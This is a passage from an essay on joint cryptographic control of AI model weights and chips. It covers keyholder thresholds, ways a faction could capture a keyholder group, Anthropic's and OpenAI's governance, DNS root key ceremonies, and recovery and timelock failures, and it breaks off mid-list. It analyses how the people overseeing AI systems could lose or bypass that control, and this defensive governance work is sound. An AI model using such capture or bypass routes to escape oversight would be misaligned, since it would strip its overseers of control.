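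*Living constitutions* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the written principles that developers use to train AI models. A constitution can't serve its purpose if it changes too easily, but if it is too rigid, it gradually stops reflecting the society it is meant to represent.

With seven keyholders, the risk that too few will be able to vote rises quickly with each extra vote required. The last column below assumes that each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable or having lost a key.

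| K | Keyholders needed to block an amendment | Chance that too few are available to amend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 1 | 30% |

If a flaw in the rules benefits one state, unanimity also lets that state veto the repair or demand concessions in return for its vote. With a use threshold of five, K = 6 seems a better compromise. Five keyholders can't loosen the rules for themselves, and one lost key or stubborn member can't block changes to the charter, though two allied keyholders still could.

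Different amendments could also have different thresholds, such as five votes to replace an outdated signature method and six to lower the use threshold. But the enforcement layer would have to classify each proposal by its effect rather than its label, as the Bybit theft showed. Otherwise, five keyholders could lower the use threshold by labeling the change maintenance.

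## Admitting, appointing and expelling keyholders

A high threshold for changing the use rule gives little protection if a smaller group can change who the keyholders are. Suppose using a system takes two-thirds of its seven keyholders, or five votes. Changing that fraction takes six votes, but admitting a member takes only a simple majority. Four allies are one vote short of using the system, so they admit two more allies. They now have six of nine votes, which meets the two-thirds threshold without changing it. This is capture, in which one party controls enough keyholders to act alone.

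A larger fraction only delays it. If the allies have a of the n votes and using the system takes a fraction q, the number of friends they must admit is

m = (qn − a) ÷ (1 − q), rounded up

If four allies among seven keyholders can admit new ones, they need to add five supporters to meet a three-quarters threshold. To meet a nine-tenths threshold they need to add 23, which other governments might notice. Only a unanimity rule would block them no matter how many supporters they added.

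Expulsion can work faster. If a simple majority can expel a member, the four allies can remove one opponent and then hold four of the remaining six votes, again two-thirds.

### Thresholds as numbers and as fractions

The founders could instead fix the use threshold at five votes, however many keyholders there are. Expelling opponents then gains the allies nothing, because they still have only four votes. But a fixed number makes admission more dangerous, because admitting a single friend gives them the fifth vote.

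| What the four allies do | Use always takes five votes | Use takes two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Admit friends | One is enough (5 of 8) | Two are enough (6 of 9) |
| Expel opponents | Never enough | One is enough (4 of 6) |
| Replace opponents with friends | One is enough (5 of 7) | One is enough (5 of 7) |

A fixed number of votes also becomes a different share of the group as the group grows or shrinks. Five votes are a majority of a committee of seven but a third of a committee of 15, and a committee of four can't reach five at all. A charter could require five votes or two-thirds of the committee, whichever is more. That stops the allies from gaining by expulsion alone, but they could still admit two friends or replace one opponent.

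It is safer to put every change of membership under the amendment rule, with the same threshold, K, as a change to the use rule. The use threshold, k, isn't enough. If five votes could admit a member and six could amend the charter, five allies could admit a sixth ally and then amend the charter however they liked. K also has to rise as the group grows, because six votes are nearly all of a group of seven but only half of a group of twelve.

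Whether the four allies' plan works also depends on the technology. It works against a multisignature, where a verifier holds a list of members that a majority vote could edit. In a 5-of-7 scheme with a shared key, the four can't give a newcomer a working share by themselves, because that takes five existing shares. They would need a fifth holder who either sympathised with them or felt bound by the vote.

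### Empty seats

If four of seven keyholders are allies but can't expel anyone, they can wait for an opponent to retire. Four of the remaining six is two-thirds, so if the charter sets the threshold at two-thirds of sitting members, the allies can use the system as soon as the seat is empty. They also have a reason to keep the seat empty or fill it with another ally.

A charter can prevent this by counting an empty seat as a vote against. Using the system then still takes five votes, and so does choosing a successor if that needs two-thirds. But the keyholders may deadlock over the successor, since neither the four allies nor the other two can fill the seat without votes from the other group. Deaths and lost keys will empty seats even when nobody is trying to create a vacancy, so any replacement procedure has to allow for this kind of bargaining.

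### Admitting people for their later votes

Newly admitted members vote on later admissions. In *Voting for Voters* (2001), the economists Barbera, Maschler and Shalev model a society that elects new members at the start of each of several periods. In their model, the founders and the list of candidates never change, one vote is enough to admit a candidate, and members care about whom they share the society with while they belong to it.

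Barbera and colleagues note that members in this position may delay electing a candidate they like who would vote in ways they don't, or hurry to elect a poor candidate whose vote they need.

A keyholder can gain by delaying an admission. Suppose keyholder A is the only founder and there are two periods, each with an election. In each period, B's membership is worth 3 to A and C's is worth −5, and B would admit C at the first opportunity. If A admits B at once, A gains 3 in the first period. In the second, B admits C, so A gets 3 − 5 = −2, for a total of 1. If A waits until the second election to admit B, B has no later election in which to admit C, and A's total is 3.

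When admission takes a majority, it makes sense for keyholders to quickly admit a candidate they dislike if that candidate will vote for one they want. Suppose there are four keyholders, and A and B want to admit X but need a third vote. They dislike another candidate, Y, who supports X. C likes Y but not X. A, B and C admit Y by three votes to one, and then A, B and Y admit X by three votes to two. C should foresee this, and would vote for Y only if having Y as a keyholder were worth accepting X as well.

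No sensible charter would let a single keyholder admit another, so the model is a poor guide to how quickly a real group would change, but a real group would face the same incentives. One remedy is to let newcomers vote immediately on how the system is used, but on admissions only after some years. In the first example, A would then admit B immediately and gain 6. However, this rule would also let the founders keep choosing members long after others had joined.

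### When members can expel each other

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006; journal version 2008) ask who survives in a dictatorship, where a powerful enough group can expel everyone else and no institution can enforce promises. Each member has some amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest, who lose all their power. Members want above all to stay in, and then to share power with as few others as possible.

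Such a group stays together because its members fear being expelled next. If three members expel two others, they can't commit to stopping there, so each of the three has to consider whether they would be safe in the smaller group. A group is stable if no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself be stable.

Suppose the members have nearly equal power, with slight differences that rule out ties. The stable sizes then follow one by one:

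- One member is stable, since nobody is left to do the expelling.
- Two are not, because the slightly stronger one has more than half the power and expels the other.
- Three are. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, and so refuses.
- Four, five and six are not, because three members can have more than half the power and three is stable. With six members, one half of the group is always slightly stronger than the other.
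- Seven are. Expelling anyone takes at least four members, and groups of four, five and six would not last.

Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, so the next is 15.

Five keyholders would therefore shrink to three. The model predicts that the two strongest would be expelled, because each of the other three gets a larger share of the remaining power with weak partners than with strong ones. If the five have powers of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, the three weakest have 3.03 out of 5.10, or about 59%.

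However, keyholders usually have exactly one vote each, which changes the stable sizes. Two equal members can't expel each other, so two is now stable. Three is unstable, because any two members can safely expel the third. The stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Five keyholders lose one member instead of two, and seven, which was stable before, falls to four. A casting vote for the longest-serving member would break every tie and bring back 1, 3, 7 and 15, so whether a committee of seven survives in this model depends on how it breaks ties.

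A stricter rule for expulsion doesn't always help. If expulsion requires at least two-thirds of equal votes, the stable group sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. A group of seven keyholders is stable, but a group of five still loses a member, because four of them have enough votes to expel the fifth and would then form a stable group.

These results depend on members preferring a smaller group, which keyholders often wouldn't. A state that joins a scheme may bring chips, money or inspectors, and outsiders may be more willing to accept the decisions of a scheme with more members. An expelled state might also keep some power, since it could seize the data centres on its territory. The model best describes a group whose members all want the same scarce thing, such as sole use of a very capable model.

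In a 2012 paper on constitutions and clubs, the same three economists extended this reasoning to rule changes and admissions. They found that members who care enough about the future may reject a change that would benefit all of them, because it would give votes to people who would then make a second change.

A stricter rule for admitting members can make a group more willing to grow. Suppose five states would all gain from admitting two neutral ones. Two of the five and both neutrals also want to admit a rival power, which the other three firmly oppose. If a majority can admit new members, the three will refuse to admit the neutrals, because the rival would then have four of seven votes in its favour. If later admissions required five of the seven votes, and four votes couldn't lower that number, the three could safely agree to admit the neutrals.

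### Ways to fill a seat

Voting by the existing members, known as co-option, is only one way to choose a keyholder. Each method gives somebody a route to capture.

| Method | Who could capture the seats over time |
|---|---|
| Co-option by sitting keyholders | A faction with enough votes to fill a vacancy |
| Appointment by an outsider | The appointer, or whoever gains control of the appointer |
| Election | A majority of the voters, or whoever decides who may vote |
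| Office held, such as head of a national academy | Whoever appoints and dismisses the office-holders |
| Lot | Whoever compiles the list of eligible people or runs the draw |

How long it takes to capture a group of keyholders depends mainly on the length of their terms. If seven keyholders serve seven-year terms and one term ends each year, an outside appointer needs five years to place five loyal people. With one-year terms, it needs at most one year. If the appointer can also dismiss keyholders early, the length of their terms doesn't matter.

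Competence requirements may not restrain an appointer much. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain that dictators often put loyalists in posts that call for competence because doing so improves the regime's chances of survival. An appointer who wants to control an AI system has the same reason to prefer a pliable keyholder to an expert one.

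If voters elect seven keyholders one at a time, a bloc with 51% of the votes wins every seat. Under proportional representation it would win about four, one too few to use the system alone in a 5-of-7 scheme.

Whoever appoints people to an office also chooses who holds any seat tied to it, so these seats are less neutral than they look in a charter that names no individuals. If three of the seven keyholders are ministers or agency heads in the same government, a change of government replaces all three at once. A president could also remove a troublesome keyholder by dismissing that person from the office, without using the amendment rule.

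A lottery has no appointer to bribe, but it can by chance select a committee that one party controls. Suppose 30% of the people on a long list would secretly obey one party. The chance that a random committee of seven contains at least five of them is about 2.9%. If a new committee is drawn every year for ten years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 25%. A single such committee could decrypt a model's weights, and this could not be undone. Longer terms reduce the risk because they require fewer draws, but they also leave a bad committee in place for longer.

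Combining appointment methods makes capture harder. If no appointer fills more than two of seven seats, reaching five votes takes at least three appointers. But blocking takes only three votes, so two appointers acting together could still block any decision that needs five.

### Anthropic's trust

AI companies already face these choices when they decide who appoints their directors, although directors vote in meetings instead of approving actions with cryptographic keys. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust to choose directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

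Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's initial public offering, states that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trust fills four of the seven seats, and that one of those four choices needs additional approval.

The trustees fill their five places by co-option, and one place was vacant when the prospectus appeared. According to Zinner, they appoint new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. Anthropic says they choose new trustees in consultation with the company. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

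Three like-minded trustees could thus choose most of the directors who make up the board's majority, and the short terms might let them entrench themselves. If a renewal takes the same majority vote as a first appointment, three trustees could drop the other two within a year, even without a formal power to expel them. Membership can change quickly. Of the four trustees in office in late October 2026, Ben Bernanke had joined in June and Christopher Stubbs in October.

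The trust has the right to appoint a majority of the company's board, but it lost its majority when one of its seats fell vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), a director resigned in May from one of the trust's four seats, and the trustees had not appointed a successor by early October, before the share sale. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, who could break a tie.

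### Who can change the trust

The trustees' control over their own succession protects them only if nobody else can rewrite the trust. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders might not need to use this power, because the threat of it could keep the trustees from opposing them.

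The company's charter gave shareholders no such override. According to loops, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The share sale added a new class of stock for employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) said the plan would give staff tie-breaking votes on some company issues. The October filing confirms that these shares carry votes only on certain matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

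If that reading is right, the trust's independence depends partly on the staff. This is a sensible check in that a few founders can't abolish the trust on their own. But a company chooses its employees, so managers who wanted to overrule the trust could, over several years, hire people likely to agree with them and let others go, much as the four allies admitted friends.

### The founders' share

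The founders choose the other three directors. Their holding company, owned by seven co-founders, has one share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Like the 51% bloc in an election held seat by seat, it can fill every one of those seats, so public shareholders, who have the other 49.9%, can't elect anyone against the founders' wishes.

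Admitting new keyholders dilutes the votes of existing ones, just as issuing stock normally dilutes a voting majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share Anthropic's co-founders vote keeps 50.1% of the votes however many others the company sells. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so a deadlock passes the decision to those shareholders instead of blocking it.

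The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, the number of people who control it may shrink. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the decision rests with a majority of the continuing founders. That means four people while all seven remain, three when five remain and two when only three do. Two people could then decide most shareholder votes at one of the world's largest AI companies, and without the minimum of three, one person could eventually have done so.

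The share depends on the number of founders, so it matters who counts as one. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the filing leaves Mann out of the group, but the company says it's still fair to call Mann a co-founder. When the share ends, the founders will lose their guaranteed majority in the general vote, and the trust will keep its four board seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

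### OpenAI's board

Under OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. No founders' share or staff vote fills any seats, so on paper the foundation has more control over OpenAI's board than the trust has over Anthropic's.

In practice the Foundation was hardly an outside appointer, because almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. Dismissing that board would have meant dismissing themselves. The Foundation's directors also fill vacancies on their own board, so a majority faction could choose new colleagues there and, through the Foundation, fill every seat on the company's board.

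An earlier version of this board gives a rare example of expulsion by majority. In November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board and dismissed Altman as chief executive. This is the expected result in the model with equal votes, where a group of six shrinks to a stable four.

Altman's removal lasted five days. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, he returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The model assumes that expelled members lose all their power, but Altman still had the support of the staff, without whom the directors would have controlled very little. Keyholders may have the votes to expel a member and still find that the engineers, chip owners or governments the system depends on side with that member.

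## Replacing lost keys and emergency recovery

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not decrypt the result of its own election because a trustee had lost a key. Members had voted online for a month to fill seven posts. The voting system, Helios, encrypted their ballots, and decrypting the tally required the keys of all three trustees. The association announced that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result, in a statement that Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*.

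The trustee was Moti Yung, according to heise online's *WTF*. Yung had helped invent share refresh more than 30 years earlier, but a refresh only updates shares that holders still have, so it could not restore the missing key. The other two trustees could not rebuild it either. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain in *REACTIVE*, a study of election trustees, that each Helios trustee creates a separate key and that two of the keys reveal nothing about the third.

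The association reran the election with a threshold of two. According to Turner's report for the news site Digit, the association also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, and Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned.

### What the lower threshold cost

Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key and a separate 2% chance of being corrupt. Under 3 of 3, a single loss causes lock-out, so the risk is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Under 2 of 3, lock-out takes at least two losses, so the risk is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. The risk of capture under 2 of 3 is also 0.12%, because capture takes at least two corrupt trustees.

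| Scheme | Lock-out | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 made lock-out about 50 times less likely and capture about 150 times more likely. The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude. Readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that 2 of 3 gives up this protection. One proposed 3 of 5, which preserves that protection and survives two lost keys, though the association would have to find two more reliable trustees.

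Capture can be harder to reverse than lock-out. The association could repeat the vote, but it couldn't make ballots secret again after two trustees had read them. A leak of model weights is also permanent. If the keyholders lose the key to encrypted weights, they have to train the model again unless someone has kept an unencrypted copy. The existence of such a copy would mean that joint control was weaker than it looked.

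A lock-out also gives power to whoever organises the restart. Another of Schneier's readers quoted the association's bylaws, which require members to approve any "substantial change to the voting system" in advance. The association announced the failure and started the new election straight away, so it apparently didn't consider the lower threshold a substantial change.

### The keyholders of the internet's root key

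A much older scheme, which secures the internet's domain name system, has replaced most of its keyholders without losing access to its root key. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a resolver, the computer that looks up addresses for users, detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from the root key. The nonprofit ICANN manages this key through IANA, which runs the internet's central registries.

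The private key sits in hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven "cryptographic officers", volunteers from the internet community who can't work for ICANN or for Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of the seven must take part before a module will sign. Each officer holds the physical key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card that the module needs, rather than a share of the root key. The policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so no officer can cause a lock-out by forgetting it.

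Seven other volunteers, called recovery shareholders, have no part in routine signing. They keep smart cards containing shares of a second key, which encrypts the backups of the root key. After a disaster, any five of them can restore this second key. ICANN keeps the encrypted backups in its own safes, so rebuilding the root key from them requires both ICANN and five shareholders.

### Replacing one keyholder

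A lost key can't be replaced until someone notices it is missing. The holder may not report the loss, either because they have died or because they don't know the card is gone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires recovery shareholders to show every year that they still have their card in its sealed bag. This check doesn't show whether the card works, and IANA tests that only about every five years.

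Regularly checking for lost keys and replacing them greatly reduces the risk of lock-out. In a 3-of-5 scheme where each holder has a 2% chance a year of losing a key, the risk of lock-out over ten years is 4.6% if nobody replaces lost keys. If the group finds and replaces them at the end of every year, the risk falls to about 0.08%.

Next, the other keyholders must establish who the successor is. The successor can't prove this with the missing key, so an impostor could claim to be a holder who had lost one. IANA keeps a pool of backup volunteers who have already passed background checks, and successors receive their materials in person at a ceremony. If the keyholders were states, this step would be hardest after a coup or a disputed election, when two governments might claim the same seat.

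The successor then needs a working share, which any quorum can supply without assembling the key. In the toy scheme with a threshold of two, the shares after the refresh were 14, 6 and 15, modulo 17. Suppose holder 2 loses the 6. If holders 1 and 3 sent their shares to a successor, the successor could recover the lost share by averaging them, since (14 + 15) ÷ 2 = 6 modulo 17, but could also work out the key.

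Holders 1 and 3 hide their shares with a random line that equals zero at x = 2, such as 7(x − 2), which they choose together over a private channel so that the successor doesn't learn it. Working modulo 17, the line's values at 1 and 3 are 10 and 7, so holder 1 sends 14 + 10 = 7 and holder 3 sends 15 + 7 = 5. The successor computes (7 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6, the missing share. Extending the line through the two masked shares to x = 0 gives 8, not the real key, 5. This works only while a quorum remains, so a group with a threshold of three must replace lost shares before only two are left.

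The old share still works, so the holders have to revoke it with a refresh in case someone has stolen it. Nobody can check that people erase their old shares, but Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing human trustees with secure enclaves that issue signed statements when they delete a share. Those statements are only as reliable as the manufacturer's hardware. An administrator could avoid proving that a working enclave had erased its share by falsely reporting that the enclave had failed, so the proposal requires the other enclaves to refresh without it.

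At IANA, a retiring recovery shareholder hands the materials to a successor at a final ceremony. If the successor takes over the same card, the share on it doesn't change, so the handover is secure only if nobody has copied the share.

The last step is a public record. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held each of the 21 places since 2010. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held the seventh recovery share, died in 2021, and David Lawrence replaced him in 2022. In the interim, the group could have lost only one more share and still had enough for recovery.

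The record also shows that 11 of the 14 officers took office between 2022 and 2025, but never more than four in one year. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, at most one officer per ceremony may retire because of long service. IANA chooses the successors, so this limit does more to slow a takeover by an outsider than to restrain IANA.

### A ceremony without the keyholders

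In February 2020, a broken safe delayed a signing ceremony by four days. Those waiting worried, among other things, about whether they could finish before the volunteers had to fly home (IANA, 2020). Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. The existing signatures lasted only until July, and without new ones, resolvers that checked signatures would have stopped working.

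ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) rank four options for the signing ceremony. The first was to hold it as planned. The second was to hold it with only the three officers for the Virginia site who lived in the United States, which left no margin if one fell ill. The third was for ICANN's staff to hold it in California without any officers present. The last resort was to stop signing and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

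ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. In March, the head of IANA had proposed either collecting three officers' keys in advance or drilling open their boxes. The Register (2020) reports that the trouble with the safe in February counted against drilling. Myasoedov (2020) replied to the proposal on a mailing list for operators that using the cards in the officers' absence would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. Four officers then sent in their keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN gave the keys, which had been sent in tamper-proof bags, to different employees. It streamed the ceremony online and let the officers follow remotely.

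The officers consented, but ICANN could have drilled the locks without their consent, because the officers' control depends on locks inside ICANN's own buildings. The design also included staff-only ceremonies from the start. The main protection is that drilling is slow and hard to hide from the auditors and cameras.

The officers also had no vote on the rule change. An internal ICANN committee consulted them before revising the procedures on 6 April, and the board approved the plan ten days later. Three of the seven officers must approve use of the root key, but ICANN can amend the rules for using it without their approval.

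During the emergency, the staff made nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, and ICANN stored the extra ones. IANA's current policy still allows this if there are reasonable doubts about holding later ceremonies. IANA and the operator of the root zone's other signing key must agree to it, with approval from their executives, but the officers' consent isn't required. If AI keyholders signed nine months of chip licences in advance, whoever stored the licences could keep the chips running after the keyholders had changed their minds.

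### The key change of October 2026

ICANN planned to replace the root key in 2021, but the pandemic delayed the change. It made a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, the hardware holding the key had reached the end of its life. ICANN generated another key in 2024.

According to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA published the new DNS root key in January 2025, signed with the old one. Resolvers that update automatically accept a new key after seeing it published for 30 days. IANA began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026. Resolvers will still trust the old key until IANA revokes it on 11 January 2027, so a thief with a copy could use it until then.

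The change went well overall. By July, ICANN had found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had accepted the new key. On 15 October, it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* recounts that one administrator reported mail stuck on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system.

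*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) traces another failure to an ASUS router. Reddit's pages loaded but their images didn't, because the router trusted only the old key and rejected valid answers as forgeries. The router had the latest official firmware, released in August. The new key had been public for 21 months, and volunteers who maintain an alternative firmware had added it in February.

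The manufacturer had not done its part, although the keyholders and the router's owner had done theirs. The owner of a home router can turn the check off, but an AI chip that enforces joint control shouldn't allow that. A manufacturer's oversight could therefore leave the chip idle until a repair arrived.

### The Liquid Network's emergency keys

Recovery keys can let their holders bypass the ordinary threshold. The Liquid Network, developed by Blockstream, lets customers deposit bitcoin and trade tokens that represent it. In 2020, moving the deposits required signatures from 11 of 15 operators. But if the network stopped for 14 days, two of three emergency keys were enough to move them, and Blockstream held all three.

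A timer on each batch of bitcoin enforced the delay. While the network was running, the operators regularly moved each batch to a new address they controlled, which reset its timer. The emergency keys worked only on batches whose timers had run out.

In June 2020, one timer ran out even though the network was running normally. Back (2020), Blockstream's chief executive, explains in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* that the operators' servers and their security modules used different settings, so some resets came slightly too late. For 40 minutes, the emergency keys could have moved 870 bitcoin, worth about $8 million. James Prestwich, the developer who made the problem public, told CoinDesk it was about an hour. Blockstream didn't use the keys, and nobody lost money.

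Blockstream had known about the bug but put off the repair earlier in the year, when the sums at risk were small. Lockdowns then kept people away from the modules, which they could update only by hand. The temporary patch changed the servers' software instead and cut the safety delay from 14 days to seven. Blockstream said a later upgrade would let the operators reassign or disable the emergency keys.

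Even without a bug, the emergency keys meant that five operators allied with Blockstream could take the money, instead of the usual 11. A reset required signatures from 11 of the 15 operators, so any five could prevent one by refusing to sign. If they refused for two weeks, Blockstream could move every deposit alone.

A much larger theft in September 2026 did not involve the emergency keys. According to Halborn (2026), an attacker used a flaw in the network's software to create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them, then exchanged them for about $320 million in real bitcoin. Narula (2026) found that the operators had worked as intended apart from the bug and that nobody had stolen their signing keys. As with Bybit, the signers approved what their shared software reported as valid.

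### Backups, delays and outside bodies

A group can keep a backup of each key to guard against loss without lowering its threshold. How well this works depends on where the backups are kept. The figures below are for a 3-of-3 scheme and assume that each custodian of a backup has the same 2% risks of loss and corruption as a trustee.

| Backups | Lock-out | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
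| One per key, each with a different outside custodian | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| One per key, all with the same custodian | 0.12% | 2% |

Separate custodians give the group the same protection against lock-out as a 2 of 3 scheme, with about a twentieth of the risk of capture. If there is only one custodian, one corrupt person is enough for capture.

Organisers still have a reason to keep all the copies of the keys. Benaloh and colleagues point out that if a volunteer loses a key, people will probably blame the organiser and the software supplier, so both are tempted to arrange for their own copies. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the administrator's safe contained the trustees' devices and thumb drives with their keys. The devices required the trustees' fingerprints, but Benaloh and colleagues think the trustees had minimal real influence.

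Trustees can also back up each other's keys. For example, three trustees could sit round a table and each give a copy of their key to the person on the left. But any two of them would then hold all three keys between them, so this is effectively a 2 of 3 scheme.

Recovery after a delay, as on Liquid, leaves the ordinary threshold unchanged while the keyholders are active. The test for inactivity is its weak point, because someone who wants to use the recovery keys has a motive to keep the keyholders offline. A government could do so by detaining them or cutting their connections. Dividing the recovery keys among several independent parties helps, since an attacker must then stop the keyholders and also win over a recovery quorum.

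An outside body can judge whether an emergency is real, which a timer can't. But if it has a spare share that works at any time, it is another keyholder, and a 3-of-5 scheme becomes 3-of-6. If it can restore the key alone, it has full control. The root key's backups avoid both problems by dividing recovery between one organisation, which keeps the encrypted copy in its safes, and outsiders, who share the means of decrypting it. An AI developer and a group of foreign academies could do the same with a backup of the key to the weights, although together they could bypass the regular keyholders.

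Recovery powers can be narrower for signing keys than for decryption keys. A recovery quorum might be able to replace one missing keyholder in any three-month period but not to issue licences. The quorum could still take control of the system, but only through several replacements, which the remaining keyholders would have time to notice and contest. A decryption key can't be recovered in stages like this, because whoever recovers it can read the weights immediately.

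### Replacing the algorithm

All these methods assume that the cryptography itself still works. In July 2026, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, after one of Anthropic's AI models found an attack on it. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. Nobody had deployed it, so the withdrawal disrupted no systems.

If AI chips had relied on a signature method that later failed completely, the threshold would have given no protection. Anyone who could forge one keyholder's signature could have forged all seven, and used them to sign an amendment installing new keyholders. Backups and recovery keys that used the same method would have failed at the same time.

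A planned replacement takes years. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would move the root key from RSA to a newer method based on elliptic curves. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the new key in 2027 and retire RSA in 2029. That schedule is reasonable while RSA remains secure, but it would be far too slow if RSA were suddenly broken.

The change also shows that ICANN controls such a route, since outsiders can comment on the root key's next algorithm but ICANN decides. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) counts 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical concerns, and Domain Brief reports that ICANN will carry out its plan unchanged.

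Chips could require two signatures from each keyholder, made with methods that rely on different mathematics, in case one method is suddenly broken. An attacker who could forge one signature still couldn't forge the other. The real keyholders could produce both, so they could approve a replacement for the broken method under the normal amendment rule, without an emergency procedure that someone might abuse. However, this adds code that must be checked and gives each keyholder a second key that they could lose.

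An emergency procedure that needs fewer votes is quicker but more dangerous. Suppose a charter let three of seven keyholders replace a broken signature algorithm, while other amendments took six votes. Those three could install a "replacement" that accepted only their own signatures. To prevent this, the chips could limit the emergency vote to switching between algorithms already installed, with public keys that every holder had registered in advance. The three could then change the algorithm but not the list of keyholders or the thresholds. Adding an algorithm that wasn't already installed would still take six votes.

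## Waiting periods, vetoes and expiring approvals

Even a high threshold fails if enough keyholders approve a change they have misunderstood. A waiting period, or timelock, is a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect, which gives people a chance to notice the mistake in time.

### How a waiting period works

An amendment with a waiting period goes through five steps:

1. Someone proposes the change in the exact form that the machines would apply.
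2. Enough keyholders approve it.
3. The enforcement layer publishes it and starts a clock.
4. For a set time, say 14 days, anyone with the power to cancel the change can do so.
5. If nobody has cancelled it, the enforcement layer applies it.

A waiting period gives people time to detect a trick or a theft, to cancel the change, or to leave before it applies. Customers of a financial system can leave by withdrawing their money, but AI keyholders can't leave as completely. A state that objects to a new rule can't take back its contribution to a trained model, though it could stop supplying chips or staff.

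A delay helps only if someone is watching. Suppose the watchers have a 50% chance each day of noticing a malicious change. They would miss it 12.5% of the time with a three-day wait and 0.4% of the time with an eight-day wait. If their daily chance is only 10%, those figures rise to 73% and 43%, and the wait would have to last 53 days to bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

The watchers also need someone who can cancel a pending change. Keyholders who were deceived will want to cancel once they learn what they signed, and those whose keys were copied can still use their own keys to cancel. Keyholders who are conspiring to make the change will let it go through. A waiting period therefore protects better against deception and theft than against a conspiracy, unless people outside the conspiracy can also cancel.

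Like a separate amendment threshold, a delay depends on an enforcement layer. It also fails if there is a faster way to make the same change. If amendments take 14 days but the keyholders can change that number immediately, they can cut the delay to zero and then amend whatever they like. Any reduction in the delay should therefore take effect only after the existing delay has passed.

### The Drift theft

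Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had no waiting period when attackers seized control of it on 1 April 2026. Its five-member Security Council controlled the exchange's settings through a multisignature, and any two members could change them immediately.

According to Choudhury's *Inside the Drift Exploit* (2026), the attackers had prepared for about six months. People posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences, deposited more than $1 million of their own money and shared software containing malicious code. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) reports that the forensic firm Mandiant confirmed a link to North Korea.

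The attackers then got council members to sign transactions that would hand over control, apparently by misrepresenting what the transactions did. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but these used a "durable nonce", a stored number that keeps a transaction valid until someone changes the number. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a signer can't revoke such a signature unless whoever controls the number changes it.

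The final days went as follows:

- On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members. BlockSec infers that the attackers already had the two signatures they needed.
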